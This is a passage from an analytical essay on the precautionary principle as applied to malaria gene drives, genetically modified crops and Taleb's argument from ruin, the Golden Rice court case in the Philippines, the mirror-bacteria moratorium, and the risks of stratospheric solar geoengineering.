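The death toll from malaria does not justify skipping trials, although it seems to favour speed. Suppose a working drive would save the same number of lives each year until another method ends malaria in 30 years, and a botched release would ruin later attempts by spreading resistance. Three years of trials would cut the period of benefit from 30 years to 27, so they would be worthwhile if they raised the chance of success by more than a ninth, for example from 60 percent to 67 percent. This threshold does not depend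 on how many lives the drive would save each year. Any risk to ecosystems would strengthen the case for trials. A moratorium that also prevented self-limiting field trials would be harder to defend, because people would keep dying during the delay and scientists would learn much less from it.

### What separated success from failure

| | Sparrow campaign | Cassava wasp | Self-sustaining malaria drive |
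|---|---|---|---|
| Specificity | removed a predator of many pests | attacked one pest | would target a few related mosquitoes |
| Trials beforehand | none | quarantine, then two sites | cages so far; self-limiting field trials are possible |
| Feedback from the field | officials inflated harvests | field counts and plants without wasps | would need monitoring across borders |
| Freedom to report failure | the government overruled scientists | researchers could drop enemies that did not work | varies by country |

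The two cases differ in too many ways to show which of these conditions matters most. The wider record of biological control also suggests that specificity and prior testing matter. The evidence for the other two conditions comes mainly from the timing of the deaths in China.

The government had expected harvests to grow once the sparrows were gone, so it demanded more grain from the counties where the loss of the birds hurt most. As late as 1960 a vice premier, Tan Zhenlin, said yields were rising steadily. Deaths in those counties rose most that year, when the state was taking an unusually large share of the crop. Wheat losses there were greatest in 1961, but by then officials had lowered their demands and begun to send grain back to the countryside, and far fewer people died. Frank and colleagues think the loss of the sparrows would probably not have killed so many people without the procurement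 rules. An honest report in 1958 could have left farmers with more to eat.

Herren's team, by contrast, could admit that its first explorers had found the wrong mealybug, and keep looking. Neuenschwander (2003) adds that later projects, such as one against a mango pest in West Africa, benefited from the procedures and trust that colleagues had already built up. Gene-drive researchers will need the same trust from governments and villagers, and the freedom to announce that a trial has failed. They will need both before the first self-sustaining release, because a later report of failure may come too late to stop the spread.

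## Genetically modified crops and mirror bacteria

Genetically modified crops, whose DNA scientists have altered directly, are meant to stay in their fields, unlike gene drives, which are designed to spread. Most critics of these crops worry about particular harms such as allergies or tougher weeds. In a 2014 paper, Nassim Taleb, a former options trader known for his books on rare events, and four colleagues went further. They argued that such crops carry some risk of ruining the whole planet, and that no benefit can justify a risk of that kind. Taleb's colleagues were the philosopher Rupert Read, the mathematician Raphael Douady, and Joseph Norman and Yaneer Bar-Yam, who study complex systems. Most biologists reject their conclusion about crops, but since 2024 many have reached a similar one about mirror bacteria, hypothetical cells made of mirror images of life's ordinary molecules.

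### Local harm and ruin

Taleb and colleagues distinguish harm that stays in one place from harm that spreads through a connected system and cannot be undone. A pedestrian who crosses the road at the wrong moment may die, but the mistake does not kill other pedestrians and may even make them more careful. Harm that spreads can lead to ruin, which is permanent, as when a gambler loses everything and cannot keep playing or a species goes extinct.

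They reserve the precautionary principle for actions that might cause ruin on a global scale. The proponent of such an action must show with near-certainty that it is safe. They accept ordinary cost-benefit analysis for everything else, so the simplest form of Sunstein's objection, that the principle forbids crossing the road, does not apply to them. They sort risks by whether the harm can spread and whether its distribution has a fat tail, meaning that one extreme event can outweigh all the others.

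| | Local exposure | Systemic exposure |
|---|---|---|
| Thin tails | safe | safe, but people should calculate the risks |
| Fat tails | safe with rigorous risk management | the precautionary principle applies |

They do not apply the principle to small amounts of nuclear power. A reactor accident can devastate a region, but scientists have studied the danger at length and it does not spread around the world, so a government can weigh it against the benefits. If there were so many reactors that the threat stopped being local, they would apply the principle. (Taleb disclosed that an American nuclear industry association had paid him for lectures in 2011.)

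Taleb and colleagues argue that genetically modified crops belong in the bottom right of the table, even in small amounts. The plants can cross with wild relatives, after which nobody can separate the two. Farmers grow a few varieties over enormous areas, and in 2014 almost 90 percent of American maize was genetically modified. Taleb and colleagues also think traditional breeding is safer, because a breeder's mistake tends to die out locally over many seasons, whereas a company can spread an engineered plant over millions of hectares within a few years.

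### Small risks that add up

The mathematical part of the argument starts from repetition. If an action has a probability *p* of causing ruin each time, and people take it *n* times, the chance of ruin at some point is

1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*.

For a risk of 1 in 10,000, this gives:

| Times taken | Chance of ruin |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01% |
| 100 | 1% |
| 1,000 | 9.5% |
| 10,000 | 63% |
| 100,000 | 99.995% |

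Taleb and colleagues add that anyone who finds the first risk reasonable has no grounds to refuse the second. They conclude that people should treat any genuine risk of ruin "as if it were inevitable".

This claim is too strong, because ruin is certain only if the risk keeps recurring and does not shrink fast enough. *Survival Strategies* (Eubanks, 2008) derives the condition for something to have a chance of lasting forever. In effect, the yearly risks must add up to a finite total. The next table shows the same starting risk of 1 in 10,000 shrinking in different ways.

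| Risk on the *n*th occasion | Chance of ruin if people never stop |
|---|---|
| stays at 1 in 10,000 | 100% |
| 1 in 10,000, divided by *n* | 100%, but it takes more than 10^4,000 occasions to reach 63% |
| 1 in 10,000, divided by *n*² | 0.016% |
| halves each time | 0.02% |

Ruin is also not inevitable if people stop taking the risk. Someone who takes the original risk ten times and then stops has a 0.1 percent chance of ruin, which may or may not be acceptable.

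Another example from Eubanks supports Taleb's distinction between local and systemic harm. Suppose a hard drive has an even chance of failing each year, and its owner adds one more copy of the data every year and replaces any drive that fails. The data then has a 29 percent chance of surviving forever, but only if the drives fail independently. If there is a constant chance, however small, of an event that destroys every copy at once, the data is certain to be lost eventually. A crop failure in one valley is like the loss of a single drive, but a fault in a variety that everyone plants could be like the event that destroys every copy.

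Holding back new technology does not end repeated risk either. Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, point out that a society that froze its technology today would still face today's dangers, including nuclear weapons, every year, and by the same formula would eventually be ruined. They also cite an estimate that natural causes such as asteroids have less than a 1 in 870,000 chance of ending humanity in any year. If that chance is constant and above zero, ruin is certain in the long run with or without modified crops. That certainty therefore cannot show which choice is worse, so people have to compare how much risk each choice adds.

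Trammell and Aschenbrenner conclude that faster technological progress often lowers total risk, because society spends less time in its dangerous stages. But in their main model, all technologies speed up together. They accept that discouraging tools for engineering pathogens while supporting vaccines may do more good than speeding up both. When each new experiment brings its own danger, as with a new organism, skipping the most dangerous experiments can also reduce total risk.

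Part of the argument from repetition is still useful. Different people take risks in different years, and regulators who judge each risk separately may approve all of them without noticing the total risk. A society that will accept a 1 percent chance of ruin in a century can take about a hundred risks of 1 in 10,000 in that time, across all technologies.

### If ruin is infinitely bad

Taleb and colleagues have a second argument, which does not need repetition. They measure harm by how much is destroyed and for how long. Extinction lasts forever, so they count it as infinitely bad. Infinity multiplied by any probability above zero is still infinity, and no finite benefit can make up for it. (In Weitzman's theorem the infinity comes from the tail of the distribution, but here it comes from the value of what people would lose.)

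If an outcome has infinite value, options that make it likely and options that make it unlikely have the same expected value. Colyvan, Justus and Regan (2010) raised this problem in *The natural environment is valuable but not infinitely valuable*, against conservationists who call nature priceless. If a species' survival is infinitely valuable, a plan with a 90 percent chance of saving it is no better than one with a 1 percent chance. Similarly, if the end of humanity is infinitely bad, a technology with a 1 in 10 chance of causing it is no worse than one with a 1 in a billion chance.

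Refusing a technology would be forbidden too. Without modified crops, a new plant disease might cause a famine, the famine might lead to a nuclear war, and the war might end civilisation. This is very unlikely, but its probability is not zero, so refusing also has an infinitely bad expected value, and Sunstein's objection applies after all.

Taleb and colleagues answer some of this by saying that people can treat certain risks as practically zero, because the Earth has survived trillions of small natural variations. That is sensible, but it abandons the arithmetic of infinite harm, in which every probability above zero gives the same result. If people may ignore some tiny probabilities, they need evidence about which ones are small enough to ignore.

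They call the appeal to famine "a deceitful strategy" and compare it to urging poor people to play Russian roulette for money. They argue that hunger comes mainly from bad policy, and that the maize Americans turn into fuel could feed two thirds of a billion people. They are right that a famine, however terrible, is not extinction. But this answers the famine objection only if refusing modified crops adds no risk of ruin, which nobody can show.

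A better repair is to drop infinite values and follow the rule of Bartha and his co-authors, which ranks policies first by how unlikely they are to cause ruin and then by their other benefits. Under this rule, a large risk of ruin is worse than a small one. Stefánsson (2024), in *A trilemma for the lexical utility model of the precautionary principle*, objects that too much then depends on where the threshold for catastrophe is set. If 1,000 patients in intensive care count as a catastrophe, some economic gain could justify a policy that risks 999, but no gain could justify even the slightest chance of 1,000. He grants that extinction may be an exception, since survival and extinction may differ in kind.

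Even when extinction is at stake, the rule gives strange advice if the difference in risk is tiny. In the NESS article *Nassim Taleb, The Precautionary Principle, and GMOs* (2014), the neurologist Steven Novella imagines an experiment that could give the world cheap, clean fusion power but has a one in a trillion chance of destroying the Earth. Novella would go ahead. A strict follower of the rule would do so only if the new energy would reduce the risk of ruin from other causes by more than one in a trillion. Either way, people must compare actual risks, and for crops that means asking biologists.

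### Whether crops can spread harm worldwide

Taleb accepts in *Reflections on the Comments About Our Nonnaïve Precautionary Principle* that a critic could rationally rebut his argument by showing that harm from modified crops has thin tails or cannot spread through the whole system. He complains that most critics instead say that progress requires risk, an argument he thinks overlooks how many new technologies fail.

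Taleb and colleagues also reply to critics who point to experience or expertise. They argue that the potato's safe arrival in Europe does not show that the next new plant will be safe, just as surviving one round of Russian roulette does not make the second round safe. On expertise, they note that scientific consensus once favoured trans fats. They also see no reason why someone judging the risk of crops must be a biologist, since a probability theorist can study roulette without being a carpenter. But that theorist already knows how many pockets the wheel has, while the chance that a modified plant could start a worldwide disaster depends on facts about plants.

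Some modified plants have escaped cultivation. In 2003 a herbicide-tolerant grass for golf courses spread from trial fields in Oregon, and it still grows wild there. But unlike a gene drive, an escaped gene follows the usual rules of inheritance, so it becomes common only if it helps the plant or farmers keep planting it. Herbicide tolerance gives a plant little advantage where nobody sprays, and most crops depend on people to survive. Michael Crawley and colleagues sowed modified and ordinary oilseed rape, maize, sugar beet and potatoes in 12 British habitats and followed them for ten years. The modified plants never persisted longer than the ordinary ones, and almost all the populations died out within a few years.

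Novella adds that invasive species, which he considers far riskier than modified crops, can devastate an ecosystem, but a new balance then forms. This suggests that even serious ecological harm, such as the snail extinctions in the Pacific, usually falls short of global ruin.

The other doubtful premise is that a crop's danger comes from genetic engineering. Genetic Literacy Project's *Nassim Taleb's Precautionary Principle nonsense and warped "GMO" pseudo-category* (2015), published by a group that supports biotechnology, argues that modified organisms have too little in common to be treated as a single class of risk. Breeders have produced herbicide-tolerant crops without inserting genes, by exposing seeds to chemicals that cause mutations, and these crops can lead to the same weed problems as engineered ones.

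Traditional breeding does not reliably keep mistakes local, either. In 1970 about 85 percent of American maize shared a trait that breeders used to produce hybrid seed. The trait also made the plants vulnerable to a fungus, which destroyed about 15 percent of the national crop. The Irish potato famine, which Taleb and colleagues use to illustrate the danger, also involved conventional plants. They acknowledge that monoculture is a concern in its own right. If so, the rule should limit how much land any one variety covers, whether or not it is genetically modified.

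### Thirty years in the field

Farmers planted a record 216 million hectares of genetically modified crops in 2025, according to AgriBusiness Global's *AgbioInvestor Updates GM Monitor with 2025 Global GM Crop Data*. That is about nine times the area of the United Kingdom. Human Progress' *The Global Proliferation of GM Crops* reports a total of 3.75 billion hectares from 1996 to 2024, using figures from ISAAA, an industry-friendly body that counts differently. ISAAA's *Global Status of Commercialized Biotech/GM Crops* (2026) counts 73 countries that have grown or imported modified crops and refers to "decades of safe use".

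This record is weaker evidence against ruin than it sounds. If the crops had a 9.5 percent chance of causing a worldwide disaster each year, there would still be a 5 percent chance of getting through 30 years without one. The billions of hectares are not billions of separate trials, because most carried the same few traits. Taleb is right that a clean record cannot rule out a small risk of ruin. The better reasons to think the risk is tiny are that nobody has described how a trait such as herbicide tolerance could cause ruin and that crops do badly in the wild.

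The record is much better evidence about ordinary harms and benefits. In 2016 the US National Academies of Sciences, Engineering, and Medicine reviewed about 900 studies and found no good evidence that food from modified crops was riskier to eat than other food. They also compared North America, where people had eaten such food since the 1990s, with western Europe, where people had eaten very little. Rates of cancer, obesity and several other conditions had not diverged in a way that matched the difference in diet.

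Wilhelm Klümper and Matin Qaim combined 147 studies in 2014 and found that adopting modified crops had, on average, raised yields by 22 percent and farmers' profits by 68 percent and cut pesticide use by 37 percent. The gains were largest in poorer countries and for crops that produce their own insecticide. In the American Midwest, insect-resistant maize killed so many corn borers that neighbours who grew ordinary maize received more than half of the total benefit.

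Harm has also spread beyond the fields, mostly because of how farmers use the crops. Many modified crops tolerate the weedkiller glyphosate, so farmers sprayed it year after year, and dozens of weed species have evolved resistance. Several insect pests have become resistant to crops that produce insecticide. In the Midwest, spraying killed much of the milkweed that monarch caterpillars eat. Mateus Dias, Rudi Rocha and Rodrigo Soares linked the spread of glyphosate-tolerant soy in Brazil to about 500 extra infant deaths a year in areas downstream, which they attributed to glyphosate in the water.

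Safety tests on a single crop would probably miss such effects. An expert quoted by Science Media Centre Spain praised a review by Noack and colleagues for studying the crops' effects across whole regions and countries after farmers adopted them, instead of one-off experiments. The review found effects on biodiversity, deforestation and health that differed by trait and by place. Some of the harms are serious, and regulators should have watched for them more closely. But governments can detect them and respond by restricting a herbicide or requiring farmers to rotate crops, which is what Taleb and colleagues recommend for local risks.

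Delay has also done harm, though the estimates are rough. In 2017 Justus Wesseler and colleagues calculated that Kenya could have saved between 440 and 4,000 lives over a decade by adopting modified maize in 2006. They estimated that a disease-resistant banana could have saved between 500 and 5,500 lives in Uganda. The ranges are wide because nobody observed the outcome and the researchers had to assume how quickly farmers would have switched. The Genetic Literacy Project similarly complains that Taleb ran an experiment without a control, because he never asked how risky farming is without modified crops.

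### Golden Rice in the Philippine courts

Both supporters and opponents of Golden Rice can claim to be cautious. The rice is genetically modified to produce beta-carotene, which the body turns into vitamin A. The World Health Organization has long estimated that vitamin A deficiency blinds 250,000 to 500,000 children a year, and that half of them die within a year of losing their sight. Supporters say that withholding the rice is the reckless choice. Taleb and colleagues answer that other remedies exist, such as adding vitamin A to ordinary food, and that immediate needs do not justify unknown risks on a larger scale.

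In July 2021 the Philippines became the first country to let farmers grow the rice commercially. In October 2022, opponents led by Greenpeace and Masipag, a network of farmers and scientists, asked the country's Supreme Court for a writ of kalikasan, according to Inquirer. The writ is a Philippine legal remedy for environmental damage that affects several cities or provinces. The court issued it in April 2023 and sent the case to the Court of Appeals to hear the evidence.

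Philippine court rules require judges to apply the precautionary principle when science has not fully established whether an activity damages the environment, giving the constitutional right to a healthy environment the benefit of the doubt. Experts disagreed about Golden Rice, so the appeals court ruled for its opponents on 17 April 2024. PhilRice, the government institute that developed the local variety, reported that the decision revoked the growing permit. Philippine News Agency's *CA issues Writ of Kalikasan vs. Golden Rice, Bt Eggplant* reports that the order also covered an insect-resistant eggplant and extended to field testing.

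PAN Asia Pacific welcomed the ruling in *Court Victory Vs. Golden Rice And Bt Eggplant In The Philippines 'inspiring'* as a chance to assess the effects on biodiversity properly. Stopping field tests makes that harder, since they are one of the few ways to get the missing evidence. The court modified its decision in August 2024 but kept the ban on commercial growing. PhilRice then asked the Supreme Court to overturn the ruling and suspend it in the meantime, and the case still appears to be pending. A similar dispute over the eggplant began in 2012, according to R2HE Info's *International Service for the Acquisition of Agri–Biotech Applications, Inc. v. Greenpeace*. The Supreme Court stopped the field trials on precautionary grounds in 2015, then reversed itself in 2016 because the trials had already finished.

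A rule against any course that some expert thinks might harm health fails Steel's test of consistency, because it would forbid both growing the rice and withholding it. A rule that required stronger evidence would treat the two options differently. Doctors have documented the harm of vitamin A deficiency in detail, while food regulators in Australia, Canada and the United States found no safety problem with the rice. No one has explained how a gene for beta-carotene could ruin an ecosystem.

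This does not show how many children the rice would save. Capsules and fortified food already reach many children, so the benefit depends on how many those programmes miss. The court was not the only cause of delay. Glenn Stone and Dominic Glover pointed out in 2016 that breeders had still not produced a version that yielded well enough for farmers, and they found little support for the common claim that activists had held it up. These are good reasons to compare the rice with other remedies, but they do not bear on whether it carries a risk of ruin.

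### Why biologists gave up a project of their own

Many of life's molecules come in two forms that mirror each other like a left and a right hand. Living things use only one form of each, such as left-handed amino acids in proteins and right-handed sugars in DNA. A mirror bacterium would be built from the opposite forms. According to BBC Science Focus, chemists already make individual mirror molecules, which could be useful as drugs because they tend to last longer in the body. Unlike these molecules, a mirror cell could reproduce.

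On 12 December 2024, 38 scientists called for a halt to any effort to create mirror bacteria. They included two Nobel laureates and published a 299-page technical report with the warning, according to Noema's *The Doomsday Organism*. The Biologist's *Danger in the mirror* says that some of them had worked towards mirror life before deciding against it. Scientists rarely argue against their own research, so the warning is harder to dismiss as fear of the unfamiliar.

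Immune systems identify many invaders by molecules that fit together like a hand and a glove, and the scientists worry that a mirror bacterium might not fit. The viruses and microbes that normally keep bacteria in check might also be unable to infect or digest it. The National Academies' *Mirror Image Biology* (2026) summarises the feared result as disease in people, other animals and plants. In a passage quoted in Slashdot's *Scientists Discuss Next Steps to Prevent Dangerous 'Mirror Life' Research*, the scientists could not rule out that a mirror bacterium would spread "as an invasive species across many ecosystems" and fatally infect a large share of species.

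They asked that nobody create mirror bacteria unless strong evidence emerges that they would be safe, and that funders refuse to pay for attempts. This is the strong version of the precautionary principle, but they applied it narrowly and did not ask for limits on mirror drug research. They also asked for a wide public discussion. Ruslan Medzhitov, an immunologist in the group, told the American Association of Immunologists (AAI, 2025) that everyone needs to agree on how to proceed.

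Some critics object that a mirror bacterium might starve, because most of the food in nature has the wrong handedness for it. The scientists answer that some nutrients have no handedness, and that without predators even a slow-growing population might expand. Nobody knows which effect would be stronger. Other critics object to the timing. The Congressional Research Service's *Mirror Life* notes that nobody can currently make such a cell and that some scientists think it is more than ten years away. Andrew Ellington, a biochemist at the University of Texas, compared a ban to outlawing the transistor for fear of cybercrime decades later.

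That comparison leaves out what people would have lost without the transistor. The worry behind it, that a ban on mirror cells will be extended to useful chemistry, is reasonable.

### What institutions decided in 2025 and 2026

Scientists met in Paris in June 2025 and in Manchester later that year. UNESCO's bioethics committee recommended a worldwide moratorium on creating mirror cells, and two funders, the Alfred P. Sloan Foundation and Renaissance Philanthropy, said they would not pay for such work, according to the news site ECOticias. In October the Carnegie Endowment (2025), an American think tank, proposed starting with an international code of conduct and voluntary promises from scientists and funders. It suggested that governments could then regulate the key technologies, but thought this needed more discussion.

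According to ECOticias' *Scientists warn about synthetic bacteria that could threaten life* (2026), the WHO explained in February 2026 why mirror life could plausibly cause catastrophic harm. In March, the United Nations' scientific advisory board concluded that the ability to develop it was growing. In November, Nield's *Scientists Fear 'Mirror Life' Could End Humanity* (2026) described a possible way to detect mirror organisms. None of these bodies can stop a determined laboratory, and two foundations' promise does not bind governments or companies.

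### Where the argument from ruin fits

| | Modified crops | Mirror bacteria |
|---|---|---|
| How harm might spread | mainly where farmers plant the crops | the cells would multiply by themselves |
| Proposed route to global ruin | none specific | many species might fail to recognise the cells |
| Evidence from use | 30 years, over billions of hectares | none |
| People who depend on them | millions of farmers | nobody |
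| Main loss from refusing | higher yields, less insecticide, possibly vitamin A | some knowledge, perhaps cheaper mirror drugs |

The argument fits mirror bacteria better mainly because scientists have described how the harm could become systemic. Different species usually resist a disease in different ways, so an outbreak in one leaves most others unharmed. If many species shared a weakness, that protection would fail, as it does for Eubanks's hard drives when one event can destroy them all. The danger is still hypothetical, but it has a coherent biological explanation, which is what Resnik requires of a plausible threat.

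The formula for repeated risks is also more relevant to mirror bacteria. Suppose, using invented numbers, that 50 laboratories kept mirror bacteria for 20 years, and each had a 1 in 1,000 chance of a leak in any year. The chance of at least one leak would be 63 percent. A careful laboratory can lower its own risk but not anyone else's, and if the cells could spread as the scientists fear, one leak might be enough. Good containment at each laboratory may therefore not be an adequate substitute for not making the cells at all.

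Yet the case for restraint holds even if the possible harm is finite. Creating mirror cells meets Gardiner's four conditions for maximin: nobody can estimate the odds, people would lose little by doing without the cells, the worst outcome is unacceptable, and the threat is realistic. An expected-value calculation also supports restraint. If creating the cells had only a one in a million chance of killing a tenth of humanity, the expected toll would be about 800 deaths. Someone would have to show that living mirror cells offer a comparable benefit that mirror molecules made by chemists do not.

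This also makes mirror bacteria an easy case, in Steel's sense, so it cannot show that people should accept a large sacrifice to avoid a minute chance of ruin. The warning came unusually early, and people can escape Collingridge's dilemma because they can learn more without creating mirror bacteria. Immunologists can test how immune systems respond to mirror molecules that cannot reproduce. Strong responses would weaken the case for a ban.

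It is hard to decide where research toward mirror bacteria should stop. Cara (2026), in *How Seriously Should We Take The Threat of Mirror Life?*, notes that some scientists want a ban and others would settle for heavy restrictions. If governments banned only finished cells, laboratories could come within a step of making one, and a single reckless group could then finish the work. If they banned every mirror molecule, patients would lose possible drugs, even though those molecules cannot cause the danger by themselves. A sensible limit lies somewhere between the two, and governments can set it more easily now than after a company has built a business on work that the limit would prohibit.

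## Solar geoengineering

People would lose little by never making mirror bacteria. Solar geoengineering is a harder case for precaution, because the planet is already warming and leaving it alone is dangerous too. The usual proposal is to put particles in the stratosphere that reflect some sunlight back to space. The American panel that warned about carbon dioxide in 1965 suggested spreading reflective particles on the sea. In 2006 the ozone chemist Paul Crutzen revived the idea of reflecting sunlight in case governments failed to cut emissions. Nobody has tried it on a scale that could affect the climate. Supporters of research want to test it in stages, while many opponents think that only a test on the whole planet would be informative.

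### How the particles would cool the Earth

Aircraft would release sulphur dioxide into the stratosphere, about 18 kilometres up. Over several weeks the gas turns into sulphuric acid, which collects into droplets. Droplets about half a micrometre across, roughly the wavelength of visible light, scatter sunlight well and send some of it back to space. Rain washes similar droplets out of the lower atmosphere within days. It does not rain in the stratosphere, so droplets there stay up for about a year while winds spread them around the world.

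When droplets collide and merge, the larger ones reflect less light per tonne, absorb more of the heat rising from the Earth and fall sooner. Adding sulphur to an existing cloud tends to make its droplets larger, so doubling the spraying may produce less than twice the cooling.

Reflective, an American nonprofit that supports research on solar geoengineering, estimates in *How much would experiments involving SO2 releases reduce our uncertainty* that each million tonnes of sulphur dioxide released per year would eventually lower the global temperature by 0.07 to 0.17 °C. Four recent models gave a much narrower range, 0.10 to 0.12 °C, but their agreement was partly luck. The models that produced the thickest haze per tonne also cooled least for a given haze, and Reflective's scientists saw little physical reason for the two errors to cancel. They therefore combined each model's haze per tonne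 with each model's cooling for a given haze, and took the middle 80 percent of the 16 results as their range.

Cooling the planet by 1 °C would take about 6 million tonnes a year at the top of that range and about 14 million at the bottom. *From Particles to Policy* (2026) estimates that a full programme would need roughly 17 million tonnes of particles aloft and 2,000 aircraft. Such a programme would offset about two thirds of the heat that a doubling of carbon dioxide traps.

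### What Pinatubo showed

Most of the evidence that solar geoengineering would work comes from volcanoes, according to the European Space Agency's overview *Stratospheric Aerosol Injection*. In June 1991, Mount Pinatubo in the Philippines put about 20 million tonnes of sulphur dioxide into the stratosphere, and the planet cooled by about 0.5 °C for a year or two. The Asian monsoon was much weaker than usual the following summer, and scientists measured a loss of ozone.

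The Pinatubo eruption is a natural precedent, like the cosmic rays in the argument about colliders, but a less exact one. It was a single pulse, and the droplets fell out before the oceans had fully responded. The eruption cooled the planet by about 0.025 °C per million tonnes, about a third of the lowest value in Reflective's range for continuous spraying.

The Pinatubo eruption probably also exaggerates how much steady spraying would weaken the monsoon. The monsoon is driven by the contrast in temperature between land and sea, and land cools faster, so a brief dimming like Pinatubo's disrupts rain more than a lasting one. MacMynowski, Keith and colleagues varied the strength of sunlight in a climate model over cycles of 2 to 64 years (*Can we test geoengineering?*, 2011). Relative to the change in global temperature, rainfall over India changed about six times as much in the 2-year cycle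 as in the 64-year cycle.

Aircraft would also release material differently from a volcano. An aircraft would leave a narrow plume of nearly pure gas, while an eruption fills a huge volume of air with gas, ash and other chemicals. Reflective's *Why field experiments will be necessary to understand stratospheric aerosol injection* identifies three poorly understood steps: how the gas mixes in the aircraft's wake, how the plume spreads, and how new particles form. The first two determine the conditions for nearly everything that follows. Some climate models cannot reproduce the particles that scientists observed after Pinatubo, which is a reason to doubt their forecasts for aircraft.

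### The main hazards

Sunlight drives evaporation, so dimming it reduces rainfall. If people used particles to cancel all the warming from carbon dioxide, there would be less rain than before the warming. The particles also warm the lower atmosphere directly, which changes clouds and rainfall, according to Zachary McGraw and Lorenzo Polvani in EGU's *Advances in Understanding Solar Radiation Modification Technologies* (2026).

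The effects depend on the latitude at which people spray the aerosols. Petchetti and Visioni (2026), in *Classifying detectability and time of emergence across different Stratospheric Aerosol Injection strategies*, summarise earlier simulations in which spraying at the equator cooled the tropics too much and the poles too little. Equatorial spraying also reduced tropical rain more, per degree of tropical cooling, than spraying farther from the equator. Spraying in only one hemisphere would push the tropical rain belt towards the other hemisphere. Whoever chooses the latitudes therefore also chooses which regions benefit most.

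Sulphate droplets can also damage the ozone layer, because they provide surfaces on which chlorine compounds react, much as Antarctic clouds do. Reflective cites the eruption of La Soufrière in the Caribbean, which released about 300,000 tonnes of sulphur dioxide and, on a pessimistic estimate, reduced polar ozone by 0.6 percent. A deployment would use many times that amount every year. The danger should shrink as the chlorine from CFCs slowly disappears, and some scientists hope to avoid it by using another material, such as chalk.

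If people stopped spraying suddenly, the particles would fall out within a year or two and the warming they had offset would return. If they had been offsetting 1 °C and two thirds of it returned within ten years, the planet would warm by 0.67 °C in that decade from this cause alone, about two and a half times the present rate of human-caused warming. Wildlife and farmers would have far less time to adapt than if nobody had sprayed. Since much of the carbon dioxide stays in the air for centuries, people might have to keep spraying for generations or find a way to remove the carbon dioxide.

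The danger of stopping suddenly depends on how much warming the spraying masks. If it were 0.1 °C, the rebound would be hard to notice. Andy Parker and Peter Irvine also argued in 2018 that governments would have months to restart the programme before temperatures rose much, and could keep spare aircraft in several countries. A sudden end would then require a political collapse or a disaster that disabled all the aircraft, and either would be the worst time for a second shock. Seth Baum and colleagues called this combination a "double catastrophe" in 2013, and it is the most plausible way spraying could contribute to ruin.

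The last hazard is political. People who believe that particles will solve the problem may put less effort into cutting emissions. Economists call this moral hazard, as when insured drivers take less care. Spraying would do nothing about the carbon dioxide that makes the sea more acidic, and rising emissions would require ever more particles. Wagner and Zizzamia, in *Green Moral Hazards*, examined similar fears in American history and concluded that rejecting the technique for this reason is often unproductive. They suggest that opponents instead use the debate to draw attention to emissions, though nobody knows whether people would respond by doing more to cut them or less.

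### Which two worlds to compare

A planet cooled by spraying aerosols into the stratosphere would differ both from today's planet and from one kept equally cool by lower emissions. *Timescale for detecting the climate response to stratospheric aerosol geoengineering* (2019) concerns how long it would take to detect the second difference. The planet with lower emissions is clearly preferable because it would have neither the extra carbon dioxide nor the aerosols.

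Once the carbon dioxide is in the air, people deciding whether to spray particles have to compare a warmed world with spraying to the same warmed world without it. A drought in the sprayed world counts against spraying only if it is worse than the droughts, floods and heat that people would otherwise have had.

In 2019 Peter Irvine and colleagues modelled a world with twice the natural amount of carbon dioxide, with and without dimming the sun enough to halve the warming. The dimming worsened the change in water supply or extreme rain on less than 0.4 percent of ice-free land. The result supports moderate cooling, but the model dimmed the sun instead of simulating a cloud of particles, so it left out ozone loss, heating by the particles and the cloud's uneven spread.

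It also leaves out moral hazard and sudden termination. Both can be added using the rule from the fossil fuel section that damage grows as the square of warming. The numbers here are invented, only to show how the hazards combine. Suppose the emissions cuts that governments have planned would leave the world with 2.5 °C of warming, and spraying would reduce that by 1 °C. If the prospect of spraying weakens those cuts, warming without spraying rises to 3 °C.

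| | Warming at the surface | Damage |
|---|---|---|
| Planned cuts, no spraying | 2.5 °C | 6.25 |
| Planned cuts and spraying | 1.5 °C | 2.25, plus side effects |
| Weaker cuts and spraying | 2.0 °C | 4, plus side effects |
| Weaker cuts, and spraying fails | 3.0 °C | 9, plus the harm of a sudden rise |

With the planned cuts, spraying is worthwhile if its side effects do less than 4 units of harm. With weaker cuts, that limit falls to 2.25. Suppose the side effects do 1 unit of harm and spraying fails with probability *p*. Expected damage is then 5(1 − *p*) + 9*p*, or 5 + 4*p*, which is below 6.25 only if *p* is less than about 31 percent. Any harm from the speed of the warming would lower that threshold further. Moral hazard and termination are therefore more dangerous together than either alone, because weaker cuts mean that more warming returns if spraying stops.

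### Precaution on both sides

Margaretha Wewerinke-Singh, a legal scholar, and her co-authors think precaution forbids solar geoengineering. They hold that international law ordinarily restrains an activity until evidence shows that its risks are acceptable, but that any programme large enough to supply that evidence would impose the same risks (University of Amsterdam, *Precaution means non-use*, 2026). "We would be answering one experiment on the climate system with a second," Wewerinke-Singh said. They conclude that governments should not develop the technique, test it outdoors or use it, though ordinary climate research could continue.

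They also criticise a working paper published by the United Nations Environme Programme in May 2026, which found that the technique is not currently a viable response but described further research under global oversight as prudent. They further argue that the Paris Agreement commits countries to limit warming to 1.5 °C with little or no overshoot, so spraying to manage a large overshoot would not count as meeting the goal. That may be legally correct, but it does not show that missing the goal would be worse with spraying than without it.

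Supporters of research also appeal to precaution. Crutzen proposed spraying as a fallback in case climate policy failed, and Reflective says avoiding field experiments is reckless if it means deciding about a planetary intervention with inadequate models. In September 2026, a scientist told a panel in New York that the technique should be treated as a serious option, according to *Solar geoengineering has no 'showstopper' risks, scientist tells New York panel* (2026).

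The legal scholars Davies and Vinders (2025), in *Geoengineering, the Precautionary Principle, and the Search For Climate Safety*, examined how European Union law deals with this clash. The Union's treaty makes precaution a rule of its environmental policy. The rule is normally used to compare a risky product with a safe status quo. With solar geoengineering, both going ahead and holding back are risky, and nobody has applied the principle in court to such a case. Lawyers usually regard research as the precautionary choice, and nobody has used the principle to stop it.

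The main fears about research are political. A small release would not hurt anyone, but it might create momentum towards deployment, weaken support for cutting emissions or alarm other countries. Davies and Vinders compare opposing research on such grounds to refusing to study a treatment for lung cancer because smokers might then not quit. People rarely reason that way in medicine. They still think decision-makers should consider these fears, because the harms could plausibly happen, and should ask whether a milder measure than a ban would address them. One such measure would be to keep emissions targets legally separate from any plans for cooling.

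They conclude that EU law requires a full review of what is known about the risks of acting and of not acting, and usually leaves the choice to politicians. A permanent decision either way would be irrational and unlawful, since the evidence will change. They accuse the European Commission's expert advisers of reviewing only one side. In their view, the advisers saw that a world with low emissions would be safe and treated the policy of aiming for it as equally safe, although the policy might fail. Europe cannot prevent that failure by itself, because most emissions come from elsewhere. (A project on responsible research into solar geoengineering helped fund their article.)

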